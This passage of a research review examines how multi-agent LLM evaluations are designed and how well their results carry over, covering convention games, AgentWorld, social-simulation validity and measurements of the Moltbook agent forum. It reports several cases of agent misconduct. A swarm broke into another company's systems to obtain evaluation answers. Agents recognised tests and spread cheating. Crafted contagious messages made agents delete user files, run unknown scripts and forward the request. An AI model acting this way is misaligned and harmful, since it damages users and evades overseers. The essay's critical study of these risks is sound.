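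Contracts added only 3 points, and in Chicken they did harm. Models often pressed ahead when a contract said that the other side would yield, and the share of games that ended in disaster rose from 6% to 38%. Exchanging messages raised it from 6% to 26%. A developer who saw only the overall averages would conclude that contracts and messages are both at least harmless.

### Long tasks for teams

Agents that share a goal can still fail to reach it. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents 100 tasks for teams of three to twenty agents in an online role-playing game, along with 100 variants written by an LLM. In one task, miners dig up ore, a smelter turns it into iron bars and smiths make weapons from them. No agent has all the skills or materials. Each takes one action per round, can't see what the others see and learns about them only through chat. The team has 25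 to 55 rounds, and a program checks the final state of the game.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52.0% of the 100 main tasks, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 45.0%, GPT-5 Mini with 36.0% and DeepSeek R1-70B with 20.0%. These are mostly small, cheap models, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 work together. GPT-5 Mini completed fewer tasks than Gemini 3 Flash despite sending four times as many messages.

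Shu and colleagues then ran Gemini under other conditions.

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Team with a written plan but no chat | 17.6% |
| Team without chat | 22.9% |
| One agent with all roles and items | 28.6% |
| Team with chat (the normal test) | 52.0% |
| Team whose coordinator sees every message | 60.0% |

Communication clearly helps, since a team that can't chat does worse than a single agent. The smaller differences are less certain. The lower percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes in 34 or 35 tasks, which is about the size of a subset that the researchers used for other comparisons. If they also used it here, the apparent harm from a written plan is the difference between six successes with the plan and eight without it. The single agent may also have been at a disadvantage unrelated to collaboration. If it took one action per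 round, as each team member did, a team of ten could take ten times as many actions.

Shu and colleagues also wanted to know whether the agents had worked together or one had done everything. They had an LLM start from the action that completed a task and trace backwards, round by round, which earlier actions had made it possible. The score is the share of all actions that appear in these traces. A human checked 84 of the LLM's judgements and agreed with 69.

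In the tasks that Gemini completed, about 61% of the agents' actions contributed to success. Its average over all tasks was only 0.320, because every failed task counts as 0, however useful the individual steps were. The researchers' conclusion that less than a third of the actions contributed to success is therefore misleading. Most of the gap between the two figures reflects failures that the success rate already records. Counting only completed tasks also changes the order, putting Claude Haiku 4.5, at 65%, ahead of Gemini.

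### How groups settle on a convention

Sometimes a group has no task and only needs to agree, as when people settle on which side of the road to drive. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) described an experiment of this kind in a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. The journal version has a more precise title, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Öz (August 2026) reported on the experiment in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

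Half of the agents start with one meaningless label and half with another. At each step the program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and their current labels, and prompts it to choose a label to support. The agent has no memory and gets no reward for agreeing. LLMs tend to choose some labels over others, especially "yes" over "no", so the researchers used arbitrary letters and kept swapping them at random.

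Let m be the difference between the two camps as a share of the group, so that a split of 30 to 20 gives m = 0.2. For nearly all of the models, the probability of choosing the first label was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0 an agent chooses at random. At β = 1 and a split of 30 to 20, it joins the larger camp with a probability of about 60%, which is just that camp's present share, so the majority has no tendency to grow. At β = 3 the probability is 77%, and the majority grows.

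A growing majority does not guarantee complete agreement, because an agent still picks the other label with a probability of roughly e^(−2β) when everyone else agrees. If each of N agents chooses once, about N·e^(−2β) of them will do so, which is below one only if β is greater than ½ ln N. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Since β also tends to fall as the list gets longer, most models have a critical group size above which full agreement is practically impossible. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

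The researchers ran 20 simulations per model with groups of 50 agents, and the GPT-4 Turbo agents reached agreement in all of theirs. For the headline figure of 1,000 agents, their preprint reports only one run for GPT-4 Turbo and relies on the measured β for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is reasonable because the formula uses β to predict what a group will do, and anyone can measure β by showing one agent invented lists. A careful test of one agent could therefore have anticipated the group result.

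Nobody told these agents to agree, but the only information they had was the others' choices. De Marzo told Öz that the experiment shows that "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, the team found in a follow-up study that groups can also agree completely on a wrong decision.

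Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used an older design in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly pairing agents from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair named one of ten letters, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and didn't know that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group used the same letter by about round 15, where a round is as many encounters as there are agents. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

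Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first choice. With only two letters to choose from, the preference appeared by an agent's third encounter, so a test of the first choice alone would have missed it. Agents almost always repeated a choice that had just succeeded and dropped one that had failed, but they treated the two letters differently when their memories were mixed. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing letter. Once there were enough of them, the other agents all switched to that letter.

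In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) then varied only the size of the group. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose either word after each one, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups without calling the model again. The simulations closely matched direct runs with LLMs.

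Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups could strengthen a model's initial preference, create one or reverse it. When the choice was between "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When it was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies.

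A researcher who tested one group size could therefore get the direction of the bias wrong for another. The simulation also works only because the game is small. Agents that write free text have far too many possible histories to list, so running a larger group may be the only way to learn what it does.

### Failures and settings covered

A student's 2025 literature survey, whose newest references date from April of that year, found 32 papers with multi-agent evaluations of LLMs. It sorted them by three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with partly different goals cause harm; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Miscoordination was measured in 26 papers, conflict in about half, and collusion in only 5. Some papers fall into more than one category.

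All five collusion papers used party games such as Werewolf, in which secret teams try to deceive the other players. These games can show whether an agent can collude, but they are poor evidence of whether it would do so elsewhere, because the rules require deception. Most papers had no connection to the dangers that AI developers plan for. The exceptions were three papers on persuasion, one on autonomy and one on automated AI research.

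The survey covered the first 500 results of a keyword search, plus a few additions, so it surely missed some work. Its collusion papers, for example, don't include the 2024 pricing experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, or EconEvals from March 2025. But its finding that there were many team tasks, few tests of collusion and little realism seems broadly right for early 2025.

Since then, researchers have filled some of the gaps. Vending-Bench Arena and Anthropic's pricing game let agents collude in a market without making deception part of the rules. GT-HarmBench starts from a catalogue of AI risks, and Anthropic's three programmer agents compete over a task that developers actually give to agents. Researchers have also used debates. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza had agents with assigned personalities debate contentious topics, and found that across hundreds of debates they moved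 towards agreement without being told to. AgentWorld uses longer tasks and larger teams to test the kind of failure that researchers had already studied most.

Tests still cover collusion against the people in charge much less thoroughly than collusion against customers. The survey proposed a test in which two research agents try to convince a reviewer that a failed safety method works. None of the newer tests described here puts agents in a comparable situation.

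## When a result from a constructed test does not carry over

Repeating a constructed test 21 times can show that its result is not a fluke, but not that the same agents would behave that way in a real shop or codebase. The result may depend on a pattern in the model's training data, a hint in the instructions, an option the researcher left out, or the model detecting that it is in an experiment.

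### Recall, role-play or interaction

Suppose three LLM sellers settle on a high price. They may be reproducing a pattern from their training data, which surely covers cartels. They may be playing the shrewd merchant their instructions describe. Or each may have found during the run that rivals punish a price cut. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a 2026 position paper, calls these mechanisms training-prior retrieval, prompt-induced role compliance and genuine interactional emergence, respectively. Any of them, or a mixture, could produce the same prices, so we can't tell from the prices alone which was at work.

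The position paper discusses using LLM agents in place of human subjects in research. It concedes that GPT-4 simulations have closely matched the effects of hundreds of experimental treatments on people, including some published after the model's training data ended. But it argues that predicting an outcome doesn't identify the process behind it. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) therefore uses the measured effect of an intervention as evidence, and checks whether that effect holds across models and wordings.

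With the three sellers, an experimenter could change the costs and demand so that the textbook price is no longer profitable. Sellers that still charge it are probably recalling it. She could also reword the role but keep the payoffs. If prices change, compliance with the wording explains part of the original result. Finally, she could replace a seller's rivals with a recording of their prices from another run, so that the seller sees a similar history but its price cuts provoke no response. If it keeps its price just as high, the rivals' reactions were not holding the price up.

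Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, made comparisons of this kind with twelve small models that anyone can download. One comparison used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of 100 points and a responder accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a responder who rejects receives 40 points. An agent that follows the payoffs should reject any offer below 40, while one that reproduces the usual human threshold will accept an offer of 33 or 37.

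Only the one model trained for reasoning set its cut-off for accepting offers in the right place. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which looks like the human habit. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40, so neither recall of the human habit nor the payoffs explains its choices. Bin Tareaf could see these differences only because he set the offers himself. When the models made their own offers, seven of nine never made one in the range where habit and payoff disagree.

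Bin Tareaf also re-examined the naming game, the paired design that Ashery and colleagues used to study conventions. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) asked whether such conventions reflect social dynamics or regularities inherited from training data. Bin Tareaf's agents at first seemed to agree without negotiating, but they had all seen the ten names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement every time, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the agents now negotiated. He attributes the agreement mainly to a shared preference for certain names, so both training and interaction seem to have contributed.

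Instructions had large effects too. Describing the agents as self-interested eliminated cooperation in two models. Swapping the order of the two available actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, even though it gave the agents no new information. Changing what the agents were told shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, and presenting the same information differently did so in 8 of 71. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* warns that repeated interaction can amplify such small differences into different outcomes for the whole group. Larger models may be less sensitive to these changes than the twelve tested, which all ran on a single consumer graphics card.

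Recall and compliance are real behaviour too. A customer who overpays is harmed just as much if the sellers learned to collude from a textbook. The mechanism still matters for deployed agents because it helps predict where the result will recur. A recalled pattern should recur in situations that resemble its source, compliance should recur where operators write similar instructions, and an effect of interaction should recur where agents can see and respond to one another's moves.

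### Designs that suggest the answer

In one experiment on fake news, researchers instructed the agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias" and then reported that 56.1% of them did. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects problems of this kind from published simulations and proposes six principles for avoiding them. The principles were written for simulations of people, and some matter less when the agents themselves are being studied.

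| Principle | What it requires | Does it apply to a study of deployed agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, preferences or way of thinking | Only if the deployed agents differ; many are copies of one model |
| Interaction | Agents affect one another instead of reading the researcher's summary of what others did | Yes, for claims about how agents influence one another |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | If the deployed agents have memory |
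| Minimal-Control | Instructions contain no unnecessary hints | Yes, unless real operators give the same hints |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | Yes, unless the deployed agents would know as well |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with data on real people, not only with a simplified theory | Yes, but with data on real agents |

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 41 papers and assessed the 32 whose code was available. Only four satisfied all six principles. These are the researchers' own judgements, settled by discussion, but some breaches are easy to see. Several studies of herd behaviour, for example, simply told a single model how many others had chosen an option and asked for its choice.

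The team then reran five experiments in a framework that enforces the principles. The share of agents with confirmation bias fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. In an experiment on whether friendships and enmities settle into a consistent pattern, the share of balanced cases fell from 60.7% to 10.9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the earlier findings fail to replicate. That seems right for the friendship experiment but too strong for confirmation bias, which about a third of the agents still showed. The framework enforces all six principles together, so it is also unclear which one mattered most.

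A test with a leading instruction can still be useful. Operators write leading instructions too, and Fish's pricing experiment was informative because it compared two of them. But it is a mistake to give every agent the same hint and then describe the result as unprompted behavior.

### What the designer leaves out

A researcher can remove a hint from a test once she notices it, but she can't observe agents using an option she never gave them. Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* that fixed tasks, closed environments and narrow scores exclude much of what matters in a society, such as coalitions forming and institutions breaking down. They want researchers to build worlds in which the agents and the environment keep changing each other, and see unpredictability as a strength.

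They support this mostly by reviewing existing systems, not by showing that a particular fixed test gave a wrong answer. Bin Tareaf's naming game is a better example. His planned variations didn't include shuffling the names, so the test couldn't have shown how much the shared order of the names sped up agreement. He added the shuffle only after an audit of the transcripts suggested it.

The example also supports a reply to Chen and colleagues. A researcher can correct a fixed test after noticing what it lacks, but an option that the agents never had leaves no trace for her to notice.

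Giving up the fixed sandbox also has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues mention that it is hard to keep an open-ended world both stable and diverse, to evaluate unexpected behaviour, and to scale up. Losing clean comparisons may be a greater drawback. Bin Tareaf's conclusions rest on 9,115 runs, most of them in comparisons that change one factor at a time. If the rules of a world change along with its agents, two runs soon differ in many ways, and nobody can tell which difference produced the outcome.

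### Models that recognise the test

People often change their behaviour when they know that someone is studying them, and models may do so too. Zhou and colleagues gave five models the instructions from the 32 studies and asked them to infer what each study was about. GPT-4o and Qwen-3 were right in 53.1% of cases.

Bin Tareaf's 2026 benchmark includes two checks on whether agents recognise the experiment and act differently because of it. One shows a model the instructions outside the game and asks it to name the experiment. The other names the experiment in the game's prompt to see whether that changes what agents do. Neither check is conclusive alone. A model that can name the experiment when asked may not think of it while playing. If naming it in the prompt changes nothing, the knowledge may not affect behaviour, or the model may have already recognised the experiment.

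These checks concern groups, but they test whether a model knows a famous experiment, not whether it suspects that a developer is looking for misconduct. The Hugging Face attack is more relevant. According to Anderson, the swarm stayed focused on obtaining the answers to its cybersecurity evaluation, so the agents evidently knew they were being evaluated. Recognizing a test can make agents behave well and look safer than they would be in ordinary use, which is the usual fear. It can also make them look more dangerous, as when these agents broke into another company's systems to do well on the test.

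An agent that recognises a test can tell the rest of its group. If each of 20 agents independently has a 5% chance of recognising the test, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is probably lower for copies of one model, because they would tend to recognise it together. Even so, a recognition rate measured on single agents may understate how often a group finds out.

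### Ideas that spread between agents

Several of these problems appear in research on ideas or goals that lead an agent to pass them on to others. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the risk is "real but currently limited". Anderson summarises the finding as a risk that is currently easy to mitigate. He adds in a footnote that this might be some evidence that realistic spread is hard to simulate, because researchers would need to sample the ideas that would emerge and spread in real swarms.

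Papadopoulos and his co-authors had an LLM write candidate messages, measured how well each one spread, and had the LLM revise the most successful ones over several generations. They used two settings. In one, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them started with the idea and could only send messages. In the other, agents met in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation, so the idea survived only if the agent that received it had written it into its own files.

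If a carrier passes on the idea with probability p at each meeting, the idea tends to spread exponentially when carriers meet more than 1/p other agents. Carriers that had saved the idea in a file that the harness inserts into every prompt passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough. Carriers that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in 17% of meetings and would need about six.

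Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted them completely. But the researchers found messages that led Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents to delete a user's files or run an unknown installation script, and then to pass the request on. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all of this. With Haiku 4.5, the researchers tried more than 150 further messages designed to get past the warning, and none spread beyond the first new agent.

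The details of the test support Anderson's reading better than the low risk does, since we would also see a low risk if such ideas really were easy to stop. The warning tells agents to refuse any request that they do something and pass the request on, and every message that spread well explicitly made such a request. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unlikely to produce subtler messages. They have therefore tested the warning only against the kind of message it describes.

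The messages also had a strange style, with many references to resonance, consciousness and science-fiction "nodes". Most of these themes were about as common in messages the LLM had just written as in those that had survived selection, so they seem to come largely from patterns the LLM associates with contagious ideas. Still, removing them made the messages somewhat less effective. This is another case of recalled patterns, but here the pattern affects the test material as well as the agents.

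The results didn't carry over well even from one artificial setting to another. Ideas developed in the coding project spread much less well in the paired meetings, where two of them failed to reach even the first new agent. When the researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, no ideas spread successfully using their usual method. Other posts diluted the message, and agents were more suspicious of what they read there.

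The real Moltbook gives some evidence against Anderson's reading. Papadopoulos and colleagues started with 1.4 million posts and found about 2,000 attempts to spread something like a mind virus, probably none of which succeeded. A few accounts typically wrote most of the copies, and activity faded soon after those accounts stopped. Explicit attempts therefore probably failed outside the laboratory too. But the search began with keywords, such as those used in requests to repost, so it would also have missed an idea that spread without explicit requests.

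Such ideas may well exist. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, the cheating suddenly spread, and other agents tried to stop it but lacked the tools. The cheating may have spread because it helped agents with the task they already had. In the mind-virus study, by contrast, having a task reduced spread, mainly because carriers got distracted and forgot to pass the idea on.

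Anderson's reading is fair as a tentative suggestion. The researchers themselves already call their settings "somewhat artificial" and leave ideas that arise spontaneously for future work. The claim "easy to mitigate" should be limited to explicit, machine-written messages. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents in three-player games drifted towards antisocial behaviour through interaction alone, and that repeating their instructions often made this worse. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that bad values may also arise well into deployment, when a pre-release test can't catch them.

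### Validating a simulated society

Social scientists faced similar problems with agent-based models long before LLMs. These models simulate many individuals to see what patterns they produce together. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, segregation emerges from individuals' preferences about their neighbours. Real segregation can also result from discriminatory lending and structural racism, so reproducing the pattern in a model identifies only one possible cause.

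Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed how researchers check LLM-based social simulations. Larooij and Törnberg judge a check by whether it suits the model's stated purpose. For instance, a model meant to explain polarization needs evidence about its mechanism as well as a polarized result. They found that researchers often rely on whether the simulation looks plausible, or on outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) likewise objects to treating convincing role-play as evidence of a faithful decision process. Researchers still have no agreed validation method, and *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* calls for shared benchmarks and open data.

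Comparison with human data is the most obvious check, but its result can depend on which rounds are compared and on whether the comparison is of groups or individuals. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, four players decide in each round how much of their 20 points to put into a common pool. People typically start by giving about half and then give less. Eight of eleven models began close to the human level, so most would have passed a check of the first round alone, but none ended close to it. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine models with a large human experiment and found agreement for the group as a whole but not for individual behaviour.

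Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), who support these simulations in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, consider the obstacles tractable but not yet solved, and for now recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies. Bin Tareaf, who is more sceptical, also rates nearly all of his findings as exploratory.

All of this assumes that the agents stand in for people. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) distinguishes claims about people, which require evidence that the agents resemble them, from claims about AI behaviour, for which a match and a mismatch are both informative. Seven of Bin Tareaf's eleven models gave more to the common pool at the end than at the start. That is a failure if the models are meant to simulate people, but it is useful to know for anyone who plans to let such agents share a budget.

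Matching human data is not sufficient either. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple rule that bases each contribution on what others give. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7% of the endowment, much as people's do, but this is not evidence about LLM agents. An LLM that matches human data may also be repeating published results, and it could behave quite differently in a situation that nobody has written about.

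Researchers who study agents have an advantage over those who simulate people because they can often test the model that an operator deploys instead of a stand-in. The harness, the instructions and the other agents may still differ, so researchers need to check whether the test predicts what deployed agents do by comparing its results with records of those agents in use.

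## Measuring an open platform: the studies of Moltbook

Much of the public record of how deployed agents treat one another comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts sorted into topic-based communities called submolts. People are only supposed to read, and the homepage, which *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces, has the tagline "Humans welcome to observe".

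Within days, agents appeared to claim consciousness, found a religion and call for the end of humanity. These posts made international news, although Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that people were behind most of them. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the forum until 6 October. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October, agents still published about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents became active daily. Most other studies cover six weeks or less, so their findings about agents on Moltbook usually describe the launch period.

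### How an agent joins

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program on the operator's own computer that carries out tasks with a model the operator chooses. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins the forum. The operator installs a Moltbook "skill", a text file of instructions, and confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The skill tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a checklist that OpenClaw goes through at regular intervals. From then on, the agent repeatedly downloads another file from Moltbook's server and follows it step by step, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

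An agent on Moltbook follows a personality file from its operator, the forum's own files, and anything else the operator types. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes over 40 days in 41 archived copies of the forum's files, and compared these changes with what agents did. Hard limits, such as a cap on posting, changed behaviour at once, but advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect unless it became a step in the checklist.

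In their data, 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. The checklist included an instruction to comment but none to vote, so this pattern across 100,000 agents could come from the wording of a file they all download rather than from indifference to quality.

### Which posts and accounts count

Researchers either collect posts through Moltbook's API or download an archive someone else collected. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, looked for social institutions and attacks in an archive of the platform's first nine days. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, asked whether agents respond to norms and rewards as people do. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, asked whether comments address the posts they appear under. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* scores how well agents work together.

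| Study | Period in 2026 | Agents | Posts | Comments | Links returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 Jan–5 Feb | 27,269 | 137,485 | 345,580 | 4.1% |
| Li | 27 Jan–10 Feb | 55,932 | 226,938 | 447,043 | 1.09% |
| Shekkizhar and Earle | 27 Jan–17 Feb | 22,651 that commented | 800,730 | 3.5 million | – |
| *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination* | 28 Jan–20 Feb | 90,704 | 2.73 million interactions in all | – | – |
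| Feng and colleagues | 27 Jan–28 Feb | 148,335 | 1.04 million | 3.2 million | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 Jan–9 Mar | about 121,000 | 1.31 million | 6.7 million | 3.3% |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 Jan–6 Oct | 184,909 | 4.19 million | 19.6 million | – |

Some of the seven studies use overlapping data. Zhang and colleagues use the same archive as *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination*, with a different cutoff date. Shekkizhar and Earle merged that archive with two others, and Feng and colleagues merged ten public collections. When the results agree, it is partly because the researchers counted the same posts.

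Separate collections of the same events can also differ. Li counts 46,074 comments by the account EnronEnjoyer, but the archive that Zhang and colleagues used contains only 26,018, even though both cover 5 February, when nearly all of the account's activity took place. A crawler that checks a busy forum at intervals can evidently miss many comments.

The number of agents on Moltbook depends on which accounts are counted. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). De Marzo and colleagues found 184,909 accounts that had posted or commented in eight months, about 12% of the reported sign-ups. Far fewer agents commented, roughly 23,000 in Feng and colleagues' data. Their average of 137.8 comments per agent seems to cover only those agents, because dividing their comments by all their agents gives 21. They set it beside an average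 of 7.0 posts per agent, which does cover all the agents.

Spam matters even more, because a study that keeps every post and comment is largely measuring the output of a few scripts. Feng and colleagues found that 57.2% of all posts were machine-formatted messages from a scheme for creating digital tokens, with 356,389 of them posted on 9 February. De Marzo and colleagues removed 0.8% of posts because they were flooded with spam, and those posts held about half of all the comments.

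Filtering can also remove genuine conversation. De Marzo and colleagues looked for posts where fewer than half of the comments were unique, or with fewer than one distinct author per five comments. Two agents that exchange eleven comments would meet the second criterion. If that alone is enough to exclude a post, the filter discards the kind of long conversation that other researchers say is missing.

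### Counting returned links

To study who responds to whom, researchers turn the comments into a network. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) describes one version, in which each agent is a node and a comment creates a link from the agent that wrote it to the agent that wrote the post or comment it answers. Repeated comments from one agent to another count as one link, and agents' replies to themselves don't count.

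Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if agent i has a link to agent j, and 0 otherwise. Reciprocity is the share of links that the other agent returns:

r = Σ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ / Σ aᵢⱼ

Suppose A and B comment on each other, A also comments on C, and D comments on A. Two of the four links are returned, so the reciprocity r is 50%. If we counted connected pairs instead, one of three would be mutual. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 18,855 mutual pairs among 1,151,825 links. Each mutual pair contains two links, so the reciprocity is 3.3%, but only 1.7% of the connected pairs are mutual.

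Three of the four estimates in the table lie between 2.9% and 4.1%, over periods from nine days to six weeks. Li's 1.09% is much lower, probably because of how he built the network. He counted comments on posts but not replies to comments, so when an author answers a commenter under her own post, her answer doesn't count as a returned link. His data also contain only about 12% of the comments written in the period, so a link looks unreturned if A's comment is in the sample and B's response isn't.

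### How much reciprocity chance would produce

A few per cent sounds like very little, but in a large network almost no links would be returned by accident. Li's network has 22,620 agents and 68,207 links. Each agent could link to 22,619 others, so the share of possible links that exist is

p = 68,207 / (22,620 × 22,619) ≈ 0.0133%

If the links were scattered at random, this would also be the probability that any given link is returned, and we would expect about nine returned links. Li found 742, in 371 mutual pairs, about 80 times as many. The higher estimates from other studies would be even further above a baseline of this size.

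This baseline treats all agents as equally active, which they clearly aren't. An agent that comments on thousands of others and receives thousands of comments will have some returned links even if nobody ever responds to anyone in particular. A fairer baseline shuffles the links but preserves how many each agent sends and receives. As long as no single pair is very likely to be linked, its reciprocity is roughly

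r₀ ≈ p × q²

where q is the average over agents of (links sent × links received), divided by the square of the average number of links per agent. If sending and receiving are unrelated, q is 1 and we get the simple baseline back. If the same agents do much of both, q rises quickly. At q = 10, chance alone would return 1.3% of the links in Li's network, more than he observed.

Hou and Ji compared the forum with shuffled networks of this kind. They report that patterns with mutual links were rarer in the forum than in the shuffled networks, and conclude that something suppresses reciprocity. I would not rely on this result, because nearly every pattern of three agents with any link at all was rarer than expected. Shuffling leaves the number of links unchanged, so if most linked patterns become rarer, others should become more common. They counted patterns in a sample of 5,000 agents, which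 may have contained fewer links than the samples from the shuffled networks. It is therefore still unclear whether agents return comments more often than their activity alone would predict.

The comparison with people is clearer, although the usual figures are rough. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite reciprocity of 30–60% for human online communities and 22% for Twitter, but the Twitter figure measures follows, not replies. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by counting patterns of three participants in comment networks from both Moltbook and Reddit. Nearly all the patterns were more common on Reddit, including those with returned links. The exception was one participant commenting on two others who did not respond.

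Ting and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, consider such comparisons not very useful because agents' motivations and ways of communicating differ from humans'. This is a fair objection to using human reciprocity as a standard that agents ought to meet, but we need some comparison to judge whether 3% reciprocity is high or low.

### Are the conversations flat?

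Thread depth measures how far a conversation continues below a post. A comment on the post is at the top level, a reply to that comment is one level down, and so on. The studies start counting at different numbers, so depth 0 in one study is depth 1 in another.

Most comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Zhang and colleagues put the share at 88.8%, and Shekkizhar and Earle put it at 95.0%. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads had no replies between comments, but De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% had none.

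The difference comes mostly from which threads each study included. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted every post with at least one comment, and the typical thread had two commenters. A thread with one comment is always flat. De Marzo and colleagues counted only discussions with at least 25 comments. If each comment after the first had a 5% chance of answering another comment, 95% of two-comment threads would be flat, but only about 29% of 25-comment threads would be, even though the agents behaved identically in both.

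Even the longer discussions stay shallow. Their median depth is three levels, and as they grow they get wider but hardly any deeper. This result excludes posts with 100 comments or more, for which the researchers couldn't be sure they had every comment. Those posts make up only 0.49% of all posts but received about 62% of comments.

Zerhoudi and colleagues revisited 7,243 busy posts to retrieve the full conversations and found a thread with a depth of 47. This rules out the earlier claim by Zhang and colleagues that the maximum depth they observed, 4, was the platform's structural ceiling.

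A similar problem affects the number of comments per post. Shekkizhar and Earle report a median of four and a mean of 10.1, while Feng and colleagues report that 65.6% of posts receive none. Both can be right, because the mean of 10.1 must leave out posts without comments. Shekkizhar and Earle count 3.5 million comments and 800,730 posts, which is only 4.4 comments per post.

### Do replies address the post?

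To test whether a comment was relevant to its post, Shekkizhar and Earle removed common words such as "the" from both, then divided the number of words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If a comment has three words left and one of them is among the post's fifty, it scores 1/52. They then subtracted the comment's average score against ten random posts, so a comment that would fit any post ends up near zero.

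By this measure, 65% of about 50,000 comments had no distinctive vocabulary in common with their post, and 56% shared no words with it. A relevant comment can use different words, so the researchers also compared meanings, using a model that represents each text as a list of numbers. Of the comments that shared no words, 29% were still meaningfully closer to their own post than to random ones. Roughly 40% of all comments therefore failed both tests, which is a safer estimate of the share of irrelevant comments than 65%.

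The typical comment is also short, at 22 tokens, and longer comments scored better. A reply of "Congratulations!" to any good news would fail the word test whether a person or an agent wrote it, so it would be useful to compare these comments with equally short ones on Reddit.

An LLM judge classified 28% of 2,000 comments as spam and 22% as off-topic. These percentages don't describe the forum as a whole, because the sample was deliberately made up of 500 comments with high relevance scores, 1,000 with scores of zero and 500 with negative scores.

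Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates and social media, and found that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the posts they answered. The word test's figure of 65% is close to this only by coincidence, since a comment can repeat a post's words without arguing anything, or support its claim in other words.

Agents also react to one another by writing new posts, which a study of replies would not detect. When the token messages spread into submolts about other subjects, agents wrote posts about the messages. Feng and colleagues found 886 such posts, of which 305 were complaints.

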